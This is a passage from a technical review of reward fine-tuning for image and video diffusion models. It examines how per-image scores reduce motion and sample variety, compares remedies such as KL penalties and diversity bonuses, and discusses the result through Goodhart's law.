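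The full method raised HPSv2 from 0.2506 to 0.2717 on the animal prompts. In a study with 100 prompts, two raters preferred the full method's video quality in 75.5% of comparisons and the base model's in 9.0%. Quality included texture and general appeal as well as smoothness, so we can't tell from this result whether motion improved, but severe damage to it is unlikely.

Two features of the training may explain why it caused jitter rather than stillness. The training clips started from real videos with noise added, and the model ran only the last 12 of 20 denoising steps, so much of the coarse motion came from real footage. The reward's gradient passed through only the final step, which mainly affects fine detail. Training could therefore change the fur in each frame more easily than it could change whether the dog walked.

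### HPSv3 and the loss of motion

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements in *GraftOOD*. They trained Wan2.1-1.3B, an open text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, on HPSv3. The reward was the average score of the highest-scoring 30% of frames in each 81-frame video. They used three training algorithms and tested the resulting models on 300 prompts.

| Training | HPSv3 | Dynamic Degree | Motion quality (VideoAlign) |
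|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.70 | 48.61 | −0.34 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | 28.67 | −0.43 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 | 0.21 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 4.86 | 0.47 |

Dynamic Degree fell under all three algorithms, and the run with the highest HPSv3 score lost the most. But the size of the loss also depends on the algorithm. Flash-GRPO gained only 0.41 points on HPSv3 and lost about 20 points of Dynamic Degree, while DiffusionNFT gained 2.53 and lost about 34.

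The last column is more surprising because VideoAlign's motion grade went up in the two runs that lost the most motion. VideoAlign is a learned score that grades whole clips for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. Its motion grade may have risen because a video that barely moves has few motion errors to mark down. VisionReward, another learned score for video, rose from 1.26 to 5.11 in the FlowAWR run. Someone who checked only these scores would have concluded that training had worked.

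*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) notes that the developers of another generator, LongCat-Video, also reported that rewards caused static outputs, and combined several rewards to counter this. Fu and colleagues similarly added a reward for optical flow to HPSv3, which slowed the loss of motion but didn't stop it.

Adding example videos to the training was more successful. In one sixth of the training groups, videos selected from existing collections or made by other generators, such as Kling and Seedance, replaced half of the model's own samples. With these examples, FlowAWR kept Dynamic Degree at 44.41 and still raised HPSv3 to 7.32. DiffusionNFT without examples reached about the same HPSv3 with a Dynamic Degree of only 14.24. A model can therefore produce high-scoring frames and keep its motion, but training on the score alone doesn't preserve both.

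Adding examples to Flash-GRPO gave a Dynamic Degree of 58.26, higher than the base model's. But a basketball player's body deforms in one of the videos shown in the paper, and Fu and colleagues warn that such deformation may have inflated the score. A model can therefore appear to have recovered from producing nearly still videos when it has partly moved to the opposite failure.

### PickScore and scores for whole clips

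*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports that training the same base model on PickScore by backpropagation made it worse. The paper plots the overall score from VBench-2.0, a later benchmark that combines creativity, common sense, controllability, human fidelity and physics. The PickScore run's score fell early and dropped far below the base model's, although the paper doesn't say at which step. Its best checkpoint scored 49.62, compared with 52.99 for the base model.

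This is weak evidence of damage to motion. The overall grade is the average of five, and creativity fell from 53.79 to 35.97. That alone lowers the average by 3.56 points, more than the whole decline of 3.37, because the other four grades together rose slightly. The grade for whether motion makes sense hardly changed, from 37.36 to 36.78, and the grade for following camera instructions rose from 20.68 to 22.84. The main loss was in variety between videos, which dropped from 58.6 to 29.5. None of these grades directly measures how much the videos move, so the PickScore run could have lost motion without the grades reflecting it.

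Training on VideoAlign in the same experiment went better at first. The overall grade peaked at 53.55 after 500 steps, then gradually declined. *Diffusion-DRF*'s own method, which asks a vision-language model detailed questions about each clip, reached 55.38 but also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Even a score that takes the whole clip as input can have faults that a model learns to exploit during long training.

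When Fu and colleagues trained directly on VideoAlign's motion grade, the grade rose but Dynamic Degree fell, as it had with HPSv3. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) describes a related conflict, in which training for a better match to the prompt reduces motion and training for motion weakens the match. So whole-clip scores can also reward stillness, even though they can measure motion and per-frame scores can't.

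### Loss of motion without a reward

Video models can also lose motion when they are trained without a reward. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary supervised training on about 4,000 real video clips to train Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a starting image. The share of its videos with large motion fell from 0.67 to 0.33, and a separate motion score fell from 4.39 to 2.69. In a larger model, Wan2.2, supervised training lowered the motion score from 2.96 to 1.94.

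The cause here was supervised training, so these results are not direct evidence about per-frame scores. Ye and colleagues explain that the usual denoising objective does not explicitly train a model to preserve the amount of motion, which biases it towards stable videos with little motion. Their method added rewards computed from optical flow and tracked points, and kept the motion score at 4.40 in the first model and 2.93 in the second.

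Their results show that training can remove motion for reasons unrelated to a reward, which matters for interpreting Fu and colleagues' table. The runs in that table trained on the model's own samples rather than on real videos, so supervised training can't explain the loss of motion. But repeated updates on a model's own samples might remove some motion whatever the reward. A run with an unrelated reward, such as one for a particular background color, would show how much.

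The supervised runs also show that a standard measure can be misleading. The Fréchet Video Distance, a version of FID for video, improved from 395.87 to 322.81 as Stable Video Diffusion lost its motion. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this measure depends mostly on how individual frames look and is not very sensitive to faults in how they change over time.

### Rewarding agreement between frames

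A reward for agreement might seem the natural remedy for flicker. Aoshima, Shinohara and Park (2025), in *Video Consistency Distance*, built one for generators that animate a given image. They compare the starting image $x^1$ with a randomly chosen later frame $x^i$:

$$\text{VCD}(x^1,x^i)=\frac{F-i+1}{F}\Big[W\big(A(x^1),A(x^i)\big)+W\big(P(x^1),P(x^i)\big)\Big]$$

A small image network first extracts features from both frames, and a Fourier transform splits these into amplitudes $A$ and phases $P$. Training rewards a low distance $W$, which compares the overall distribution of these values instead of matching them position by position, so an object can move without a large penalty. The fraction in front reduces the penalty for later frames, where more movement is expected.

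A video that repeats its starting image has a distance of zero, so a frozen video is optimal here too. Training reduced motion. In Open-Sora, one of the two generators tested, consistency of the main subject rose from 96.27 to 97.94, while Dynamic Degree fell from 26.59 to 17.56. In a version of Wan2.1 that starts from an image, Dynamic Degree fell from 43.82 to 39.27, a smaller drop that could partly be noise. Aoshima and colleagues acknowledge that models trained this way struggle to produce large motions.

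Cruder versions of the distance lowered Dynamic Degree far more. Comparing the Fourier values position by position reduced it to 0.00, and comparing distributions without the Fourier transform reduced it to 2.11. How strongly training pushes the model towards the frozen optimum therefore depends on the details of the distance.

Fifteen raters compared the motion in each trained model's videos with that in its base model's videos on three datasets. In all six comparisons, the trained model got more votes for natural motion than the base model did, though most judgements were ties and one of the differences was under two percentage points. This result doesn't conflict with the drop in Dynamic Degree, because a video with less movement can look more natural if the original movement distorted faces and bodies.

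Ye and colleagues found the same optimum in a physical measure of motion. If objects keep their brightness as they move, the image intensity $I$ should satisfy

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t}+\mathbf u\cdot\nabla I=0$$

where $\mathbf u$ is the velocity of each pixel. When they trained a model to push the left-hand side towards zero, the videos became blurred and static. In a still video nothing changes and nothing moves, so both terms vanish. They instead trained a classifier to tell the pattern of these residuals in real videos from the pattern in generated ones, and used its output as a reward.

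Aoshima and colleagues also tried image scores in preliminary runs with HPS, PickScore and an aesthetic score, and the later frames drifted drastically away from the starting image. They show this only in pictures, but it has a plausible explanation. In text-to-video, such scores could produce stillness, because the model can make every frame equally attractive and nearly identical. A model that animates a given image can't improve that image, so if the image scores poorly, the later frames can score better only by departing from it.

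### Good results with image scores

Several projects have trained video models on image scores and reported improvements. *T2V-Turbo* (2024) tried HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward separately, and each improved quality over the same model without a reward. The model is a "video consistency model", a term that refers to generating in few steps, not to agreement between frames. It learns to reproduce a slower generator's results while it trains on the reward, which should help preserve that generator's motion, much as training on real multiview footage helped preserve agreement between views in Narnhofer and colleagues' system.

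The final version of *T2V-Turbo* also rewards the match between the prompt and the whole clip. The choice of video-text model for this second reward affected motion considerably. Dynamic Degree was 66.39 with one model and 52.22 with another. Both scores reflect far more motion than the near-still result in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

*Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (2024) introduced VADER, which backpropagates from a reward through a video model. Its objective is the expected reward, with no KL penalty. Aoshima and colleagues credit VADER's image rewards with improving perceptual and aesthetic quality, but the same kinds of reward produced drift in their image-to-video runs. Better-looking frames are not evidence that motion survived, since the FlowAWR run in Fu and colleagues' experiment raised VBench's image quality score from 66.79 to 71.01 while almost eliminating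 large motion.

Later GRPO work often uses different rewards for video. *DanceGRPO* (2025) includes separate grades for video aesthetics and motion quality, both from vision-language models. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) does use HPSv3, but as a small part of a mixture:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match to the prompt (VideoAlign) | 1.5 |
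| Motion quality (VideoAlign) | 1.0 |
| Amount of motion, from optical flow | 0.7 |
| HPSv3, in two versions | 0.1 each |

The weights may understate HPSv3's influence. In Fu and colleagues' FlowAWR run, HPSv3 rose by 3.40 points and VideoAlign's motion-quality score rose by 0.81. If the scores changed by those amounts and were not rescaled, the two HPSv3 terms would add 0.68 to the reward and the motion-quality term would add 0.81. The optical-flow term is then an important safeguard, because both other scores can rise as a video becomes still.

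## What do per-image scores do to variety among separate samples?

Training on a per-image score usually makes separate samples for the same prompt more alike. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore, and the average visual difference between such samples fell by 42%. In theory, training without a KL penalty continues until only the highest-scoring kind of image is left. With a penalty, the theoretical optimum keeps every kind of image the base model makes, but a weak penalty can make most of them extremely rare.

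### Separate samples and views of one object

A multiview model shares information between views as it generates them, and training can damage this sharing. Four separate requests for "a fox" produce independent samples, each from its own starting noise, so no information passes between them. They become more alike only because the distribution they all come from gets narrower.

The same training can still cause both failures. Suppose a score slightly favors foxes seen from the front. A single-image model trained on it will draw more foxes from the front, so separate samples will lose variety. A multiview model trained on it may draw faces in views that should show the side or back, making the views inconsistent.

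### How one kind of image takes over

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the loss of variety by dividing a model's images for one prompt into modes. A mode is a distinct kind of image, such as a particular composition or style. If mode $k$ has share $w_k$ and average score $\bar r_k$, they describe training without a penalty by

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big)$$

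where $t$ measures the amount of training. Modes that score above the current average grow, and the rest shrink. This growth raises the average, so a mode that was once above it can later fall below it. In the end only the highest-scoring mode survives.

Suppose that foxes seen from the side score 0.80, foxes seen from the front score 0.82, and each makes up half of the base model's output. The equation then gives

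$$\frac{w_{\text{front}}}{w_{\text{side}}}=e^{0.02\,t}$$

| $t$ | Share of frontal foxes | Chance that two samples show different modes | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.810 |
| 50 | 73% | 39% | 0.815 |
| 100 | 88% | 21% | 0.818 |
| 230 | 99% | 2% | 0.820 |

Nearly all the variety disappears while the mean score rises by 0.01. On PickScore's full scale, a gap of 0.02 between two images means a predicted chance of only 50.5% that people prefer the higher-scoring one, so training can eliminate a mode that people like almost as much as the one it keeps.

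*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same pattern for reinforcement learning in general. Under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at a constant rate. The paper concludes that poor exploration and weak penalties do not fully explain collapse, because the goal of maximising expected reward already produces it.

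GRPO's division by the spread of scores can speed up the loss of variety. If a group contains equal numbers of images scoring exactly 0.80 and 0.82, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0.2 and 0.8. When scores also vary widely within each mode, the division magnifies the gap between modes much less.

Variety can rise before it falls. If only 10% of the base model's foxes faced the front, training would first make the two modes more equal, and variety would rise until about $t=110$. If two modes had the same average score, the equation would leave their ratio unchanged, so the prediction that only one mode will remain assumes that one mode scores best.

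In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved that if nothing restricts the model, maximising the expected score leads it to produce only the single highest-scoring image. They concluded that this collapse doesn't depend on faults in the score. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead attributes collapse to training too hard on the score's biases, such as a preference for overexposed pictures.

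Both explanations can apply. If people like front and side views equally, the 0.02 gap is a bias in the score, and correcting it would remove the pressure towards front views. But if people slightly prefer front views, optimizing for a perfectly accurate score would still eliminate side views.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal result multiplies each image's base probability by an exponential of its score, just as it does for whole sets of views. If all the images in a mode score the same, the mode's final share is

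$$w_k\;\propto\; w_k^{\text{ref}}\,e^{\bar r_k/\beta}$$

where $w_k^{\text{ref}}$ is its share in the base model. These are the shares that training without a penalty would reach at $t=1/\beta$. The fox table therefore also gives the ideal final shares for two penalties, with 73% frontal foxes at $\beta=0.02$ and 88% at $\beta=0.01$. At $\beta=0.1$ the share would be only 55%. The difference is that ideal training with a penalty stays at these shares, while training without one passes through them on its way to collapse.

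Researchers draw apparently opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives some probability to every option if the base model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings, such as a weak penalty, concentrate the optimum itself on a single mode. They disagree about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$. At that setting, the ideal model would still give the side view some probability, but it would draw about 485 million frontal foxes for every fox seen from the side.

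A suitable $\beta$ is hard to choose in advance because it depends on the scale of the score, including any rescaling during training, and can vary between generators. When Jena and colleagues trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore by backpropagation, the larger one, SDXL, made good images with a penalty weight of 10. The smaller one, version 1.4, broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each weight they tried required a separate 32-hour run on an H100 GPU.

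Real training can also lose modes that the ideal result would keep. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that the penalty acts only on images the model generates during training, so once a mode stops appearing, the updates don't push the model to bring it back. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another cause. When the network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a weak penalty favors a narrow approximation that almost always earns the reward over a broad one that fails more often.

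### How much variety standard training removes

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* is especially useful because its experiments include the base model. The researchers generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and compared images for the same prompt using DreamSim, a measure of visual difference trained on human similarity judgements. They also measured recall, which is roughly the share of the base model's images that lie close to one of the trained model's images. The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore, with the score rescaled from 0 to 1. DRIFT is their own method.

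| Training | PickScore | DreamSim difference | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.07 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.08 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.859 | 0.440 | 0.13 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.17 |

Training on HPSv2 instead had a similar effect, reducing the DreamSim difference by 40% under plain GRPO. For the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on PickScore reduced it by 49%. The loss therefore occurs with more than one score and more than one generator.

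The drop in recall probably overstates the loss of variety. Recall also falls if every image takes on a new style, even when the images still differ from each other as much as before. The DreamSim difference compares the trained model's images only with each other, so it is better evidence of narrowing. But some of the lost variety may have come from failed images that weren't worth keeping, and neither measure separates these from good ones.

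The KL penalty made little difference here, which seems to conflict with the Flow-GRPO experiments. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty preserved quality and variety when they adjusted its weight to keep the divergence from the base model small and nearly constant. The penalised run in the table may have had a weaker penalty. Its result shows that adding a KL penalty isn't enough by itself, but a stronger one might still work.

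### A bonus for rare images

*DiverseGRPO* changes the reward so that it depends on the other images in the group. It measures the DreamSim difference between every pair of images made for a prompt and uses these differences to sort the images into clusters. An image $i$ in cluster $k$ then receives

$$R_i=Q_i+b\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

where $Q_i$ is its ordinary score, $N$ is the number of images in the group, $n_k$ is the number in its cluster, and $b=0.7$. If 15 of 16 foxes face the front, each of those 15 gets a bonus of 0.72 and the one seen from the side gets 2.8.

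A mode's bonus grows as the mode becomes rarer, so training can settle on several modes instead of one. In the example with scores of 0.80 and 0.82, and no further rescaling, the two rewards become equal when about 51% of the foxes face the front. A bonus this large relative to the gap in scores risks rewarding malformed foxes, which are also rare, so the ordinary score has to penalize bad images enough to outweigh their bonus.

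The researchers tested the method on the image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. They compared it with standard GRPO after both methods had reached similar quality.

| Generator and training score | DreamSim difference: standard | DreamSim difference: DiverseGRPO | PickScore: standard | PickScore: DiverseGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
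| Flux, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

Variety was 19% higher in the first comparison and 14% higher in the other two, though the paper's abstract gives the range as 13 to 18%. These runs also changed the penalty on early denoising steps, so the bonus doesn't account for all of the gain. The paper's plots show more variety with the bonus and the new penalty together than with the new penalty alone.

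The table in *DiverseGRPO* leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety the method preserved. The researchers left the KL penalty out of the standard runs because it slowed the improvement in quality, so we also can't tell whether their method works better than a well-chosen penalty.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* compared its own method, DRIFT, with DiverseGRPO, using DreamSim to measure variety. With PickScore as the reward, DiverseGRPO prevented about 23% of the loss of variety that plain GRPO caused, and DRIFT prevented 34%. With HPSv2, they prevented only 8% and 23%. Most of the loss remained with both methods, and this finding is more reliable than the comparison between them, because researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own.

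DRIFT also rewards an image for its average difference from the others in its group. It caps this bonus because low-quality images can look unusually different. During training, DRIFT adds noise to the encoded prompt and learns from a cluster of similar images chosen from a larger pool, which reduces the influence of images with extreme scores.

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* claims to prove that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But the total reward for a finished image is its score plus a multiple of its difference from the others, so the bonus can change which images earn the most. The usual proof for bonuses of this type requires the extra term to be zero in the final state, and here it isn't. If the bonus did leave the best policy unchanged, it could delay collapse but not prevent it.

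Other proposals adjust the reward according to how probable an outcome already is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes each outcome's share proportional to its reward. In the fox example, the shares would be 50.6% and 49.4%. However, adding the same constant to every PickScore value would change these shares without changing any predicted preference. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good outcomes that are rare in the base model, by enough that all good outcomes would be equally likely in the ideal result. They tested this on language models and models that generate chemical structures.

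### The first third of denoising

Training can also preserve variety by limiting how much it changes the early denoising steps, which determine an image's layout. *DiverseGRPO* generated groups of images that shared their first steps and then continued separately. The more steps the images shared, the more alike they were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the total change in variety.

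The usual KL penalty is weakest during the early steps because it is divided by the variance of the added noise, which is largest then. *DiverseGRPO* therefore leaves out the division and penalizes only the first four steps, out of the ten used in training Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The 66% figure describes the steps at which differences between images arise during generation, but it doesn't show that reward training removes variety mainly through those steps. The ablation is more direct evidence, because the early penalty preserved some variety even without the bonus for rare clusters.

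Jena and colleagues had used the same idea in 2024 without changing the training. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2 with the backpropagation method DRaFT. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", SDXL lost most of its variation in pose and background after training on PickScore. Their remedy, Annealed Importance Guidance, starts each image mainly with the base model's predictions and gradually shifts to the trained model's, so the base model provides varied layouts and the trained model improves the details.

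In a user study, the method produced more varied and better images than DRaFT alone. Users can also adjust the balance between the two models without retraining. But the method would preserve less of the reward's benefit if the score mainly improved an image's layout.

### More samples per prompt

Higher scores and greater variety can sometimes go together. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, compared a standard policy-gradient method, PPO, with a version called LOOP that generates several images per prompt. LOOP compares each image's score with the average of the others:

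$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

With an aesthetic score as the reward, LOOP with four images per prompt averaged 7.71 on test prompts, compared with 6.68 for PPO. In a separate comparison on four animal prompts, LOOP with four images reached the highest scores, and PPO had the lowest variety on every prompt. Using more images per prompt raised both the score and the variety. Neither method used a KL penalty.

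Gupta and colleagues suggest that comparing several images helps the model improve different modes instead of amplifying just one. Less noisy updates may also help, since noise can eliminate a mode by chance even if it scores as well as the others. But generating more images doesn't change which mode has the highest average score. LOOP would still collapse eventually in the ideal dynamics, so the experiment is evidence about how training proceeds, not where it would end. Four prompts are also too few to show that the pattern is general.

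### Choosing the starting noise

Adjusting the starting noise can also increase variety without changing the model. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) do this for a batch of four images in *It's Never Too Late*. They generate the images, measure how much the images differ and how well they score on HPSv2, and backpropagate through the generator to improve the noise. A further term keeps the noise close to the size the generator normally receives.

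With SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator, the method raised the DreamSim difference from 0.262 to 0.457 and HPSv2 from 0.284 to 0.292. With a fast version of Flux, the DreamSim difference rose from 0.307 to 0.446, but HPSv2 fell from 0.304 to 0.293. The method didn't optimise DreamSim in these runs, so the gain in variety isn't limited to the measure it optimised.

The results show that a generator can be capable of varied images that ordinary sampling rarely produces. They don't show that the method can undo the effects of preference training, because the experiment didn't compare the same generator before and after that training. If reward training had removed side views for every normal starting noise, changing the noise couldn't restore them. The method also requires extra computation for every batch, while a successful change to training would require it only once.

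### Loss of variety in text models

Text models also lose variety after training, but preference training isn't always the main cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much the answers from each successive version of Olmo 3, an open language model, differed in meaning on 15 tasks. In its "Think" series, supervised training on example answers removed 62% of the base model's variety and preference training removed another 4%. In the "Instruct" series, which used broader examples, the losses were 38% and 23%. The Think model had little variety left before preference training, so the 4% doesn't show that the method is harmless. Versions trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning kept 93% of its variety on average, though their rewards differed from the image preference scores discussed here. Some of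 the lost variety had come from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

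## Is this Goodhart's law, and does a better score cure it?

People usually state Goodhart's law as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Per-image training that makes a set of views less consistent fits this description, which doesn't explain why the consistency is lost. A more accurate per-image score would reduce errors in rating single images but still wouldn't measure whether the images are consistent with each other. How much harm this omission does depends on the generator and the training method as well as the score.

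### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal. For a multiview model trained on PickScore, the proxy is the sum of six scores and the goal is six good views of the same fox.

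*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy is $M=G+Z$, where $G$ is the goal and $Z$ is independent noise. Outputs with a high $M$ tend to have a high $G$, but they also tend to have lucky noise. If both follow bell curves, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the expected value of the goal as

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=\mathbb E[G]+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\big(m-\mathbb E[M]\big)$$

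If the goal and the noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in the goal. The goal still improves, so this kind of noise can't explain why a set would get worse than it was before training, but other kinds can. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring outputs.

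In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An example would be a single picture with harsher colours than anything in a score's training data. The set with three fox faces is a less obvious example, because each picture may be ordinary and only the combination is strange. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtype that comes closer to the fox set, called model insufficiency, in which the proxy is a simplification that works well enough on typical outputs but fails under selection. However, they have in mind errors that a better estimator could avoid, and no estimator that takes one image at a time can measure agreement between two.

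*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever linked it to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't help anyone learn. HPSv2's correlation with people's geometry grades may have a similar weakness, because the quality of a text-to-3D system probably affects both how good its pictures look and how good its shapes are. Reward training can improve the pictures directly without changing the shapes. This explains why consistency might not improve, but not why it would fall.

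*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An image generator has no such goals and doesn't plan around its score, so this form doesn't apply here.

Model insufficiency is therefore the best match, but a loose one, because Goodhart's law in the strict sense requires a measure that tracks its goal at first and then stops. In the earlier example of an animal drawn from the front and from behind, two-faced pairs scored higher than correct ones before any training, so the score was a bad guide to consistency from the start. The example with failed smears fits the law better, because high scores went with consistency until training had removed the smears.

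### What a perfect per-image score leaves out

A score can have two faults that are easy to confuse. It may misjudge single images, for example by overrating overexposed ones. It may also ignore how images relate to each other, even if it judges each one exactly as people would. More comparisons and larger networks can reduce misjudgement, but they can't make the score account for the relation between images.

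Suppose a model draws gray foxes and red foxes, each from the front and from behind. Two of the four possible pairs match in color and two don't. For any per-image score $R$, the matching pairs have a combined score of

$$\big[R(\text{gray front})+R(\text{gray back})\big]+\big[R(\text{red front})+R(\text{red back})\big]$$

The mismatched pairs have the same combined score as the matching pairs, because both totals add the same four numbers. So no per-image score, however accurate, can rank both matching pairs above both mismatched ones.

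Suppose that people who see one picture at a time prefer the gray fox from the front and the red fox from behind. A perfect score might give each fox 0.8 for the preferred view and 0.7 for the other. The gray front and the red back then total 1.6, while two fronts or two backs total 1.5. Training would favor the mismatched pair even though the score contains no error.

The omission doesn't always do harm. If people preferred the gray fox from both sides, the highest-scoring pair would be two views of a gray fox. With unlimited training, the model would then produce consistent pairs, but it would also stop producing red foxes.

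A per-image score could detect extra faces, unlike mismatched colors, if it were given the camera position. For the prompt "a fox", people may prefer a face to the back of a head, and a perfect scoring function would reflect that preference. For the prompt "a fox seen from behind", it would rate an image showing the face lower. A better score with the right prompt could therefore fix much of the multi-face problem. It still couldn't make the colors match, because the total would be a sum of four separate scores even if each camera position had its own scoring function.

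Newer scores are more accurate, but the evidence doesn't suggest that accuracy is enough. Fu and colleagues' video model lost most of its motion even though they trained it on HPSv3, one of the newer scores. They didn't test an older score in the same setting, so HPSv3 may still do less harm than its predecessors.

### When an omitted attribute has to suffer

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising any proxy that omits something a person values must eventually do harm. In its model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but includes fewer than $L$. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where the function $C$ is continuous and strictly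 increasing in every attribute.

The main theorem adds two conditions. First, for any level of utility $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimising the proxy completely then drives utility down to $u$ or below, whatever path the optimiser takes. Since this holds for any $u$, the loss of utility has no limit if the omitted attribute can fall without limit.

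In the proof, if an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This exchange always increases the proxy's value, so optimisation can't settle until the omitted attributes have reached their minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. For a simpler version with two attributes, let image quality $q$ and consistency $c$ be non-negative, with $q^2+c^2\le 100$, and suppose the user values their sum.

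| Quality | Consistency | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

An optimiser that raises only quality improves the total at first, because the user has plenty of consistency and little quality. Past the midpoint, each further gain in quality is worth less than the consistency lost to achieve it.

Image quality and consistency don't obviously compete in this way. A photographer can take six excellent pictures of one fox, and all six will show the same animal. If both quality and consistency can reach their maximum together, lowering consistency frees no resources for raising quality, and the theorem doesn't apply.

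Quality and consistency could still compete inside a particular generator. A network has a limited number of weights, and a fast model has only eight steps to draw six detailed views and make them match. The score can also create a conflict with consistency that quality itself doesn't. In the two-view example, every extra face adds a point, so each rise of 0.01 in the mean score lowers consistency by two percentage points. This is the trade-off the proof requires, but it arises because the score rewards faces, not because resources are limited.

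The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conflict between good pictures and good sets was weak in their generator. Raising HyperScore's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered PickScore from 0.220 to 0.217, which kept about four fifths of the gain over the base model. HPSv2 rose from 0.265 to 0.270, and overall HyperScore was 6.83, compared with the base model's 6.67. Training on HyperScore alone left PickScore almost unchanged, at 0.205 compared with the base model's 0.204. Even allowing for noise and an inflated HyperScore, an unavoidable conflict should have caused a larger loss on one side. A conflict may still appear at much higher scores, since the theorem describes only where optimisation ends.

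### The case for ordinary under-specification

A sceptic could explain the failure without Goodhart's law, as an incomplete specification made worse by poor tuning. The developers rewarded attractive pictures and got them, but they didn't reward consistency across pictures, so it would be no surprise if consistency suffered. Zhang and colleagues also trained without a penalty tied to the base model, and a modest change to the reward raised HyperScore above its starting level.

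Much of the sceptic's argument is right. We can't tell from Goodhart's law which omitted properties will suffer or how soon, and the covariance between score and consistency is a better guide. But under-specification alone doesn't imply that consistency will decline, so the sceptic's explanation needs the covariance too.

Tuning is also difficult because adjusting a penalty or choosing when to stop requires knowing whether consistency is falling, which the per-image score can't show. Goodhart's law is a reason to be wary of old evidence here, since a score that tracked consistency across different systems, or early in training, may not track it later.

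A more general result also counts against relying on tuning alone. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable if improving it can never make the true reward worse. They found, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises it, that a nontrivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The gray and red foxes show that a per-image score can't do this when agreement matters. The result shows that harm is possible, but not whether ordinary training will cause it.

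If tuning is the main cause, different training methods should do different amounts of damage at the same score. Experiments on single images can test that prediction, but it helps to know first how harm usually grows as optimisation continues.

### How harm grows with optimisation

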